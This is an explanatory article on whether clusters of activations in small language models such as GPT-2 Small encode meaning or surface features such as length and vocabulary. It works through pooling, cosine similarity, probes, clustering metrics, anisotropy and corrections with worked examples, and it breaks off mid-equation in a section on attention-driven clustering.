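# Do activation clusters in small language models encode meaning or surface features?

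## Activations, clusters, and what counts as meaning

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point. If we give the model `2 + 2`, `two plus two`, and the Python line `def add(x, y): return x + y`, we can ask which two texts produce points closest together, and why.

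With hundreds of texts instead of three, the points often fall into groups, or clusters, that match what the texts are about or how they were written. A cluster alone doesn't show whether the texts are grouped by meaning or by surface features, because they can share both. The two sums mean the same thing and have no word in common, but GPT-2 splits each of them into exactly three pieces, so they could land together because of their length. `2 + 2` and the Python line share both a subject, addition, and a plus sign, so either could explain why they land together.

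### From a string to a point

GPT-2 Small splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to Hugging Face's model page, *GPT-2*. The model first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) explains that it then adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The result passes through twelve layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information from one token to another, and a small network that processes every token separately. Information flows only forward through the text, so the numbers for a token depend on that token and the ones before it.

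A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ the vector for a token is

$$x_\ell = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_\ell$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector and $f_k$ is whatever layer $k$ contributed. Information persists in this sum unless a later layer actively deletes it, so traces of the original word can survive a long way up. At the bottom there is little else. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) leaves layer 0 out of its comparisons because those vectors tend to reflect the identity of the word more than its context.

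An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In GPT-2 Small, it is a point in a 768-dimensional space; in large models, the space can have tens of thousands of dimensions. The axes have no fixed interpretation. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and the weights along with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore mostly compare angles and distances, which rotation preserves.

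### One vector per text

Comparing texts requires one vector for each, but a text of eleven tokens has eleven activations at every layer. Combining them into one vector is called pooling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the common options. The last token's activation can work as a summary, since it is the only one that depends on the whole text. The average treats all tokens equally and dilutes a signal present in only a few. Taking the maximum along each dimension keeps such brief signals but is sensitive to outliers. In the opening example, last-token pooling would compare the activations at `2`, `two` and `y`, which biases the comparison towards the final token of each text.

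Agarwal (2026) argues in *PoolBench* that researchers rarely treat the choice of pooling rule as a variable, and tests 19 rules on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The task was to separate passages that have some property, such as an academic tone, from passages that lack it. The score is the chance that a simple classifier ranks a random passage with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The best rule averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764. Six easy properties, on which every rule scored above 0.90, shrink this average gap. On properties of medium difficulty, the gap was between 0.042 and 0.113.

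Pooling can also change which property shows up. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They measured similarity between sentences that share a grammatical pattern but not a meaning, and between paraphrases. When they concatenated the vectors of the last few tokens, the sentences with shared grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer, on a scale where 0 means unrelated. Averaging the tokens lowered that score and raised the one for paraphrases, plausibly because averaging discards word order. Last-token vectors gave similar patterns with a weaker signal. Averaging therefore favours content over word order before any clustering begins.

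### The instruments

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Activations tend to lie in a narrow cone (anisotropy), so even unrelated texts can have high cosine similarity.

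Activations with 768 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so most published pictures of clusters use principal component analysis (PCA) or a similar method. PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. The picture plots the points along the first two directions. Ning and colleagues note that this assumes a large spread corresponds to meaningful structure.

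A probe is a classifier trained to read a property from activations. It is usually linear, which means it computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers and compares it with a threshold. Unlike clustering, it needs labelled examples, and it finds only the property it was trained to detect. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising which words carry which label, and that researchers introduced control tasks for this reason. In a control task, researchers give every word type a random label and check how well the probe learns those labels.

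A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. *GPT2 Small SAEs*, on Hugging Face, contains twelve SAEs for GPT-2 Small. Each turns 768 numbers into about 25,000 feature values, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Researchers can then check whether `2 + 2` and `two plus two` activate the same features.

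The last instrument, TF-IDF, does not use a language model. It represents a text by its word counts, multiplying each count by a factor such as $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of texts and $n$ the number that contain the word, so words that occur in every text get zero weight. It serves here as a text-only baseline, and *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) reran its entire clustering procedure on TF-IDF vectors to provide one. If word counts produce the same clusters as the activations, the clusters are not evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. The two sums have a TF-IDF similarity of exactly zero, so word overlap could not explain why they were grouped together, although length still could.

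### Why small models

"Small" here means up to about 3 billion parameters, far below the leading commercial systems. Small models are practical to study because anyone can download one such as GPT-2 Small, record every activation on an ordinary computer, and repeat the experiment with a different control the next day. Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest transformers they could build, hoping that patterns found there would carry over to larger ones. Shared tools also encourage researchers to keep using familiar models. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small*, a page on a public site for browsing model features, lists SAEs from early 2024 onwards and was still gaining new feature sets in November 2026. However, results from GPT-2 Small may not apply to other models.

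### Surface, style, topic, meaning

A surface feature is a property that one can identify in a text without understanding it, such as length, word choice, punctuation or format. Topic is what a text is about, and style is how it is written. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021), which presents a test for measures of style, uses this broad distinction between "how" and "what" without entering the debate over definitions.

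Meaning is harder to define. Acevedo and colleagues treat it as what stays the same under paraphrase and translation. "We must carefully observe the rules" means nearly the same as "The rules must be followed with care", but shares only its grammatical pattern with "We can barely see the stars". *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses a stricter definition, in which a text's meaning is the set of propositions it makes true, makes false or leaves open. Its example tests whether the activations encode that a chest is empty and that it does not contain the key. Clustering experiments mostly use topic as a coarse substitute for meaning, although sentences on the same topic can contradict each other, as "Interest rates rose" and "Interest rates did not rise" do.

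None of these boundaries is firm. A text about football contains words like "league" and "goalkeeper", so counting words can identify the topic, and a topic cluster may really be a vocabulary cluster. Formality is considered part of style, but writing "purchase" instead of "buy" also changes the vocabulary. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated peer reviews, lists both vocabulary and formality as lexical choices in its definition of style.

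Style and topic are also correlated. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that authors tend to write about the same topics, so a system trained to recognise authorship may learn content instead of style. *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019) describes a similar difficulty as the "vampires in space" problem, in which a genre's typical syntax usually comes with its subject matter, and separating them produces sentences nobody would write.

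The results in *PoolBench* suggest that how contrasting passages are made may affect how detectable a property appears. For some properties, Agarwal made them by rewriting the same passage without the relevant markers, which kept topic and length nearly constant. For others, the contrasting passages came from different sources. All six properties that were almost perfectly detectable belong to the group with different sources. The five on which the classifier was near chance, including hedging and causation, all belong to the rewritten group. Agarwal's reading is that those five are harder to detect, which may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the classifier relied largely on ordinary differences in vocabulary in the easy cases. Experiments with matched sentences, which express the same content in several forms, are designed to separate meaning from surface features.

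### Three claims in one sentence

People who say "the clusters encode meaning" may be claiming that meaning can be decoded from the activations, that it mostly determines the distances between texts in activation space, or that the model uses it. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Decodability is the easiest standard to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A sufficiently powerful probe could then work out the property from the activations, just as a person could from the sentence. Many researchers respond by using only linear probes, which test whether the information is easy to read out, though the paper itself rejects such limits and recommends the best probe available.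 Even a linear probe may detect a correlated feature instead of the property itself. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of grammatical category. Many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech, so a probe that picks up word identity can predict the category from that alone.

Clusters and PCA plots directly test dominance, and a property can be decodable without being dominant. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network, not a language model, trained to report two yes-or-no properties of its input. One was a simple linear function of the input and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network reported both perfectly on unseen inputs, and its final step was a linear classifier that read both from the same layer. Yet the linear property explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the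 nonlinear one about 5%. In a PCA plot, the points form clean clusters by the linear property and the nonlinear one has no clear influence, so someone judging by the plot would have concluded that the network had not learned the nonlinear property.

The gap arose partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first, and training on the hard property first narrowed it. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers. In a language model, then, format or word choice could account for most of the distance between the activations of different texts, while something closer to meaning is fully decodable but accounts for too little of that distance to show up in a plot.

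Showing that a model uses information requires an experiment on its behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria proposed by Harding, under which a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses that information to perform its task. The standard test is to remove the information and measure how the model's behaviour changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applied this test to transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets. Probes could decode how deeply nested a position was, even on strings unlike those in training, but removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cautions that an SAE feature can be easy to interpret without contributing to the task.

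In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few dimensions, often one to three, dominate cosine similarity in models such as GPT-2 and BERT, but these are not the dimensions that most affect the model's behaviour.

### The picture from BERT

Much of the expectation that deeper layers hold meaning goes back to BERT, a 2018 Google model that processes a sentence in both directions at once. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi, Khan and colleagues clustered the activations of about 210,000 word occurrences from news text, separately at each layer. In the bottom layers, words grouped by shared letter sequences. Clusters matching parts of speech and semantic categories appeared mostly in the middle and upper layers, and human annotators judged 243 of 279 clusters from the last layer meaningful. Two results that get less attention don't fit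 this pattern. Clusters matched groups of words with related dictionary senses better in the lower layers than in the upper ones, and clusters of words that share the surface property of opening a sentence appeared mainly in the last layers.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) cites evidence that newer models move from surface to abstract features earlier, and that their middle layers often hold richer information than the final ones. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on program code form some clusters of tokens with related functions, such as `abs`, `max` and `floor`, and others of variable names that merely end in 1. In the last layer of one of these models, about a third of the clusters still consisted largely of tokens with a common prefix.

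All of these clusters group single words in context, not whole texts, so they are only suggestive for the three inputs above. They also depend on the number of clusters, which both teams set by hand, at 1,000 for BERT and 350 for the code models, because the standard methods for choosing it gave no clear result.

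## How clustering is measured

Researchers measure whether texts cluster by topic in two ways. They can start from the topic labels and use a measure such as within-group cosine or the silhouette score to check whether texts with the same label lie closer together than texts with different labels. Or they can group the texts with an algorithm such as k-means or HDBSCAN, without using the labels, and then compare the groups with the topics, usually by computing purity or the adjusted Rand index (ARI). These measures can give different results because each gives high scores to different kinds of grouping.

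### Similarity within and between groups

The simplest measure compares two averages. For topics A and B, let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the average cosine similarity between texts on the same topic, and $C_{AB}$ the average between texts on different topics. The gap is

$$G = \frac{H_A + H_B}{2} - C_{AB}$$

If $G$ is positive, same-topic texts point in more similar directions on average than texts on different topics. The within-group average means little by itself because typical cosines differ between encoders, the models that turn a text into a vector. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) ran Reddit comments through three encoders. Random pairs of comments had an average cosine of 0.924 under DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, but 0.520 under BGE and 0.111 under mpnet, both trained to compare sentences. A within-topic average of 0.93 would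 therefore be far above the random-pair average for mpnet but only slightly above it for DeBERTa.

The formula has a simple geometric reading. Scale every vector to length 1, and let $m_A$ be the mean vector of topic A. Liu and Shu show that $H_A$ is then almost exactly $\lVert m_A \rVert^2$, with an error that shrinks as the group grows. The average between groups is $m_A \cdot m_B$, so

$$G \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert^2$$

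The gap therefore depends on how far apart the centres of the two groups are. It doesn't show whether the groups overlap, since two widely spread groups can have different centres and still overlap. It can also be positive when one group is tightly clustered and the other is not. Suppose texts on topic A have an average cosine of 0.95 with each other, texts on topic B 0.60, and texts on different topics 0.70. The gap is 0.075, even though a typical B text is more similar to the A texts than to the other B texts.

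### The silhouette score

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, avoided this problem by scoring each text separately. For text $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other texts in its group, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

A score near 1 means the text is much closer to its own group than to any other. A score of zero means it lies between two groups, and a negative score means it is closer to another group than to its own. The score for a whole grouping is the average over all texts.

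Take four texts with activations at (0,0), (0,2), (4,0) and (4,2), where the horizontal axis is topic and the vertical axis is form. The two on the left are about football and the two on the right about cooking. The bottom two are prose and the top two are lists. If we group them by topic, the text at (0,0) has one companion, 2 units away, so $a = 2$. The cooking texts are 4 and 4.47 units away, so $b = 4.24$ and

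$$s = \frac{4.24 - 2}{4.24} = 0.53$$

The other three texts score the same by symmetry. If we group by form instead, the other text in (0,0)'s group is 4 units away and the texts in the other group are 3.24 units away on average, which gives a score of $(3.24 - 4)/4 = -0.19$. The four points therefore cluster by topic rather than by form.

However, the calculation does not use the names of the axes. If the horizontal axis were length, with two short texts on the left and two long ones on the right, every distance would be the same and the score would still be 0.53. When the football texts in an experiment are also the short ones, a high silhouette for topic is equally a high silhouette for length. A high score shows that the labelled groups are compact and well separated, but any property that differs between them could be the reason.

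Rousseeuw designed the silhouette score for compact, roughly spherical groups, so a long thin group can score badly even when a wide gap separates it from its neighbours. Outliers can instead raise the average score. In his example, seven points coincide and an eighth lies far away. Splitting off the outlier gives an average silhouette of 0.88, even though he scores the lone point as 0. With $n$ points arranged this way, the average is $(n-1)/n$, so one outlying text among 500 would produce a score of 0.998. He warned against relying on a high average alone and recommended also looking at the scores of individual points.

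### Letting an algorithm find the groups

K-means divides the texts into $k$ groups, where the researcher chooses $k$. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, a manual page for a widely used Python library, gives the steps. The algorithm picks $k$ starting centres, often $k$ of the texts themselves, and assigns every text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its texts and assigns the texts again, until the centres stop moving. This reduces the inertia, the sum of squared distances from each text to its centre:

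$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

For the four texts above and $k = 2$, grouping by topic has an inertia of 4 and grouping by form has an inertia of 16. K-means should therefore group the texts by topic, but it can group them by form instead, depending on the starting centres. Suppose the starting centres are the two football texts, at (0,0) and (0,2). The cooking text at (4,0) is closer to the first centre and the one at (4,2) is closer to the second, so the algorithm groups the texts by form. The centres move to (2,0) and (2,2), no text changes group, and the algorithm stops. Two of the six possible pairs of starting texts lead to this grouping. Researchers therefore run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest inertia, or choose starting centres that are far apart.

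Low inertia means that the texts lie close to their centres, but it is weak evidence of real clusters, because the lowest achievable inertia falls as $k$ rises and reaches zero when every text is its own centre. Rousseeuw points out that methods like k-means always return $k$ groups, whatever the data look like. They would split even an evenly spread cloud of activations into $k$ pieces. He suggested trying several values of $k$ and choosing the one with the highest average silhouette, which at least compares the options on one scale. According to scikit-learn, k-means also handles elongated groups poorly, because inertia is based on the assumption that groups spread equally in every direction.

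HDBSCAN does not need to know the number of clusters. It looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones, and it can leave texts unassigned. First it computes a core distance $d_c$ for each text, which is the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour, counting the text itself as the first. The researcher sets $m$. It then replaces the distance $d$ between two texts $p$ and $q$ with

$$d_m(p,q) = \max\{d_c(p),\ d_c(q),\ d(p,q)\}$$

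This pushes texts in sparse regions away from everything else. HDBSCAN connects all the texts in the shortest possible tree under this new distance, then cuts the links, starting with the longest. Groups of texts that stay connected are candidate clusters, and a text that loses all its links becomes noise.

With $m = 2$, each of the four texts has a core distance of 2. The two football texts stay 2 units apart and the nearest football and cooking texts stay 4 units apart, so cutting the longest link leaves the two topics as clusters. With $m = 3$, every core distance is 4, so every link in the tree has length 4. The algorithm cuts them all at once, and all four texts become noise.

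If HDBSCAN places most texts in clusters, the activations have dense regions at those settings, which k-means cannot establish. Those regions could still reflect meaning, surface features or something else. Dropping the texts HDBSCAN labels as noise before computing a silhouette score or an ARI can inflate the result, because only the texts that were easy to group are scored. Researchers who do this should report the share of texts they dropped alongside the score.

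### Comparing the groups with topic labels

The silhouette score is an internal criterion, in the terminology of Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of clustering*. It measures how tight and well separated the clusters are, and k-means already favors tight clusters. To find out whether the clusters match the topics, researchers need an external criterion, which compares the clusters with labels that were not used in the clustering.

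Purity is the easiest to compute. Give each cluster the topic that is most common in it, and count the share of texts that this gets right:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k \max_j \lvert \omega_k \cap c_j \rvert$$

Here $\omega_k$ is the set of texts in cluster $k$ and $c_j$ the set of texts on topic $j$. Suppose eight texts cover two topics, four each, and an algorithm sorts them like this:

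| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 3 | 1 |
| Topic B | 1 | 3 |

Purity is $(3 + 3)/8$, or 75%. That is only 12 points above the average of 63% from dealing these texts at random into two clusters of four, and with two equally common topics purity cannot fall below 50%. Purity also rises with the number of clusters and, as Stanford NLP notes, reaches 100% if every text has its own cluster. High purity shows that there is little mixing of topics within clusters, but interpreting it further requires the chance level and the number of clusters.

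The ARI corrects for chance. It starts from the Rand index (RI), which looks at pairs of texts instead of single texts and counts the share of pairs on which the clusters and the topics agree. Eight texts make 28 pairs. In the example, 6 pairs share both a topic and a cluster, and 10 pairs differ in both, so the Rand index is $16/28 = 0.571$. The ARI then subtracts the value $E[\text{RI}]$ to expect from random clusters of the same sizes:

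$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E[\text{RI}]}{\max(\text{RI}) - E[\text{RI}]}$$

Of the 28 pairs, 12 share a topic and 16 do not. Two clusters of four put any given pair together with probability 12/28. Random clusters would therefore agree with the topics on $12 \times \tfrac{12}{28} + 16 \times \tfrac{16}{28} = 14.3$ pairs on average, a Rand index of 0.510. The ARI is

$$\frac{0.571 - 0.510}{1 - 0.510} = 0.125$$

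A clustering with 75% purity can be only an eighth of the way from chance to perfect agreement on the adjusted Rand index (ARI). In a Stanford NLP example with 17 documents and three classes, purity is 0.71 and the unadjusted Rand index is 0.68, but the same counts give an ARI of 0.24.

An ARI near 1 means that the clusters and the topic labels divide the texts almost identically. A low ARI is harder to interpret, because the index also falls when the clusters are finer than the labels. If an algorithm split each topic in the example into two pairs, no cluster would mix topics and purity would be 100%, but the ARI would be only 0.36. The table of counts is worth printing with the score because it shows whether the clusters mix topics or only split them. A high ARI for topic doesn't rule out other explanations. Researchers can compute it again with length bands or formats as the labels, or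 run the same clustering on word counts alone, and see whether the agreement is just as good.

### The permutation test

A permutation test checks whether a score could have arisen by chance. Researchers compute the score with the real labels, then shuffle the labels among the texts while leaving every activation where it is, and compute the score again. After many shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{shuffles that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{all shuffles}}$$

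For the eight texts, we can list all 70 ways to give four of them the label A. Of these, 34 lead to a purity of at least 75%, so the p-value is $34/70 = 0.49$, and random labels reach at least that purity about half the time. The four texts in the silhouette example are too few for any conclusion. They can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value for topic is 1/3 even though it has the best score of the three.

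A low p-value shows that the labels and the geometry are associated, but not why. If the football texts are shorter than the cooking texts, shuffling the topic labels breaks their link to length as well as to topic, so a model that encoded only length would easily pass the test for topic. If researchers shuffle labels only among texts of similar length, a low p-value must come from something other than length, but that could still be vocabulary or format.

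The p-value also doesn't measure how strong the clustering is, because with thousands of texts even a silhouette of 0.01 can be highly significant. A plain shuffle assumes that the texts are independent, but ten passages from one cookbook resemble each other for many reasons besides being about cooking. Shuffling their labels one by one treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence. Shuffling labels between whole books, so that passages from the same book stay together, avoids this.

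### Why a probe can succeed where clustering fails

The distance between two activations adds up their differences along all 768 dimensions, whereas a linear probe can give zero weight to dimensions that do not improve its predictions.

Suppose two topics have means 1 unit apart along a single dimension, where texts on the same topic vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 767 dimensions vary with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to topic. A threshold halfway between the means lies five standard deviations from each, so a well-trained probe would misclassify fewer than one text in a million. But the average squared distance between two texts is about 1,534 if they share a topic and 1,535 if they do not, so the silhouette score for the topic labels would be about 0.0003, and k-means would have almost no chance of finding the topics.

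Something close to this occurs in real models. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb, in six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters from the Pythia and OPT-BabyLM families. They took the average activation of word $i$ in class $c$ (noun or verb) and divided it into four parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

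The first part, $\mu$, is the overall average. The others are what the word contributes in both uses, what all nouns or all verbs share, and what is specific to this word as a noun or as a verb. In the deepest layer, the word accounted for 19 to 36% of the variation between individual activations, while the shared difference between nouns and verbs accounted for 1.5 to 3.1%. The part specific to a word in one class, $\gamma$, accounted for 3 to 8%, and most of the remainder depended on the context. Clusters based on distance should therefore follow words and contexts far more than word classes.

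Houghton and colleagues then trained probes on the largest model of each family. They compared uses of one word at a time, so that the word's identity could not help, and removed the direction in which nouns generally differ from verbs. The probes still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 90% accuracy in OPT-BabyLM and 94% in Pythia. When the team shuffled the noun and verb labels within each word, accuracy dropped to about 50%, which rules out an effect of how often each word occurs as a noun. The probes may have relied partly on the preceding words, since "walk" can follow "a" as a noun and "to" as a verb. A linear prediction from the preceding token's activation accounted for 11% of $\gamma$ in one model and 21% in the other, but the probes used individual activations, which contain more of the context than the averages used to calculate $\gamma$.

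Linear probes can also produce false positives. In 768 dimensions, a probe can perfectly fit any labelling of up to 769 texts, even a random one, except when the points are arranged in special ways. So only accuracy on texts the probe was not trained on counts as evidence. Conversely, HDBSCAN can separate some groups that no linear probe can, such as when one group of activations forms a ring around another.

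### Pictures in two dimensions

PCA plots mislead mostly by omitting dimensions. In Liu and Shu's data, the first principal component accounted for 32% of the variance of the DeBERTa vectors but only 3 to 4% for the two sentence encoders. A two-dimensional plot of either sentence encoder's vectors could therefore show at most 8% of their variance, and groups that overlap in the plot may be well separated in other dimensions. A gap in a PCA plot is real, because a line that separates two groups in the plot corresponds to a flat boundary between them in the full space. But the plot exaggerates the gap's importance because it omits the directions in which the groups overlap.

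How researchers prepare the activations also affects what a plot shows. Ning and colleagues plotted activations from GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B. In both models, the vector at the first token of a text was so long that it could hide all other structure, so they often excluded it. For their plot of how activations change from layer to layer, they also scaled the vectors to length 1, because the longer vectors of the later layers would otherwise have dominated the plot. In several plots they averaged over the text passages to reduce clutter. These choices suit a study of layers and token positions, but in a study of topics, averaging over passages would remove the differences being studied.

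They also plotted the first six principal components against each other in all 15 possible pairs. In GPT-2, a pattern that depended on token position was visible in every pair. In LLaMa, it was clear in pairs of early components and disappeared in later ones. Readers who saw only one plot could therefore reach different conclusions about how strongly position shapes LLaMa's activations, depending on which plot they saw.

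UMAP, the other common method, connects each activation to its nearest neighbours in a network, then arranges the points on the page so that neighbours stay close, rather than projecting them. This makes local groups easy to see, but the sizes of the groups and the gaps between them are unreliable, and settings such as the number of neighbours change the picture. Ning and colleagues used PCA to study token positions because UMAP does not meaningfully preserve geometric shapes. A silhouette score computed from UMAP coordinates partly measures UMAP's layout, so scores should come from the original activations.

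The scikit-learn documentation recommends reducing dimensions with PCA before running k-means, because Euclidean distances become inflated in very high-dimensional spaces. Keeping 50 components loses much less information than keeping two, but it still discards low-variance directions like the topic dimension in the example above.

### Anisotropy and outsized dimensions

The high similarity of random texts under DeBERTa is an example of anisotropy. Activations at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second coordinates, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. If every text shares that first coordinate, only the second distinguishes one text from another.

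Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each dimension contributes. The cosine is a sum over dimensions, and the contribution of dimension $i$ is

$$\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

In the example, the first coordinate contributes 0.99 to the cosine and the second −0.01. Over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, the average cosine in the last layer of GPT-2 Small was 0.885, and three of the 768 dimensions supplied 97% of it. The imbalance was more extreme in XLNet, which also has 768 dimensions. One dimension in its last layer had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

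A large constant value would raise every cosine equally and leave the ranking of pairs mostly intact, so they also tested whether the same few dimensions determine which pairs look similar. They removed those dimensions, recomputed the cosines, and checked how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. In the last layer of GPT-2, the figure was 82% after removing one dimension and 23% after removing three. In BERT's second-to-last layer, it was under 5% after removing one. In the lowest layer of both models, removing even five dimensions made almost no difference.

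These dimensions respond strongly to surface features. In all the models tested, their values were unusual for full stops, for the first token of the input, or for both. Across layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. An experiment that represents each text by its last token's activation could therefore cluster texts by whether they end in a full stop.

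Liu and Shu recommend reporting the average cosine of random pairs, and the share of it that comes from the leading directions, before interpreting any difference in similarity. In their DeBERTa data, a single direction carried 99.9% of the average cosine. Most of the differences they examined reflected comment length.

### Corrections and what they distort

Researchers use three main corrections. Centring subtracts the average activation $\mu$ from every activation. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation:

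$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The last, known as "all-but-the-top", centres the activations and then removes the first few principal components, often about one for every hundred dimensions. The four texts from the silhouette example show how much depends on the choice:

| Correction | Silhouette by topic | Silhouette by form |
|---|---|---|
| None, or centring | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Standardising | 0.17 | 0.17 |
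| Removing the top component | −0.50 | 1.00 |

Centring doesn't change the silhouette because it moves all the points together, leaving the distances between them the same. Standardising rescales the wide topic axis and the narrow form axis to the same width, so the two groupings score equally, and the score no longer shows which property dominates the original distances. Removing the top component deletes the topic axis. This corrects the measurement if that axis is an artefact of full stops, but removes the main finding if it really is topic, and the geometry alone isn't enough to tell which.

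Timkey and van Schijndel judged the corrections by whether they brought cosine similarity closer to human ratings of word similarity. Standardising worked best, and helped everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Centring failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The outsized dimensions there have high variance as well as a large mean, and subtracting the mean doesn't change the variance. Removing seven components did little for the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another relative of BERT. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, but no number helped much for GPT-2. A fourth option, comparing the ranks of the values rather than the values, helped in every layer but often less than the others.

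After correction, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. Earlier studies had concluded that these models lose information about word meaning in the later layers, but the outsized dimensions seem to have caused much of that apparent loss. However, standardising also amplifies dimensions that hardly vary, including any that contain only noise. Its effect depends on the choice of axes, and it works well here because the outsized dimensions happen to line up with single axes.

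Centring vectors before computing cosine similarity can reverse a result. Liu and Shu reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment in which some writers had received an idea from an AI system. With the original vectors, stories by writers who received one idea were more alike than stories by writers who had no help, under all three encoders. After centring, cosine similarity showed the opposite under all three. The AI-assisted groups contributed two thirds of the stories' overall mean, so their stories lay closer to it and had short vectors after it was subtracted. Cosine similarity ignores length, in effect scaling every vector to length 1, and this magnified the random differences between the short vectors. The original effect returned when Liu and Shu instead measured each story's squared distance to the centre of its group, without this scaling.

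In experiments with two groups of equal size, centring sets the overall mean to zero, which makes the two group means exact opposites. The average dot product between the groups therefore cannot be positive. Negative similarity between two topics after centring is partly a result of centring itself, and two random groups would show it too, though usually much more weakly.

Removing components gave unreliable results in the Reddit data. Liu and Shu tested whether one political group's comments had become more alike than another's after 2022. When they removed the top component from the DeBERTa vectors, the estimate was +15.1 standard deviations if the comparison began in 2019 and −2.3 if it began in 2021.

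The effect of a correction also varies between models. Houghton and colleagues ran their noun and verb analysis on raw and standardised activations. For the largest OPT-BabyLM model, the results were almost identical. For the largest Pythia model, standardising reduced the shared noun–verb difference from 12.4% to 8.6% of the structure they were measuring, and cut the overlap between the word and class components to about a quarter.

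## Clusters produced by the architecture and by training

The activations of a transformer with random weights also form clusters, even though it has learned nothing about language. This is partly because attention, the step that moves information between tokens, can move token vectors closer together regardless of what the tokens are. Training then adds clusters based on which words tend to follow which.

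### Why attention pulls tokens together

For each token, an attention step computes a weighted average over the tokens in the text and adds it to the token's own vector. Two learned matrices, the query and key matrices, determine the weights. A third, the value matrix, transforms the vectors before averaging. In the simplest case all three are the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The weight of token $j$ in the average for token $i$ is then

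$$\frac{e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_k}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the average favours similar tokens.

Suppose two tokens have vectors of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, and $\beta = 1$. Each token's average weights the token itself by 0.62 and the other by 0.38. Adding the average and scaling back to length 1 turns each vector about 10 degrees towards the other, leaving them 40 degrees apart. A second layer reduces the angle to 23 degrees. Over the two layers, the cosine similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.92, and the calculation doesn't use the tokens' identities.

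The attraction depends on the value matrix. If that matrix were the negative identity, the layer would subtract the average instead of adding it, and the two tokens would move apart.

### The collapse theorem

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, studied what happens if this process continues indefinitely. They treat the layers as continuous time, and they keep every vector at length 1, as a simplified version of the normalisation step in real models. The tokens then move over the surface of a sphere according to

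$$\dot{x}_i = P_i\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}\, x_j\right)$$

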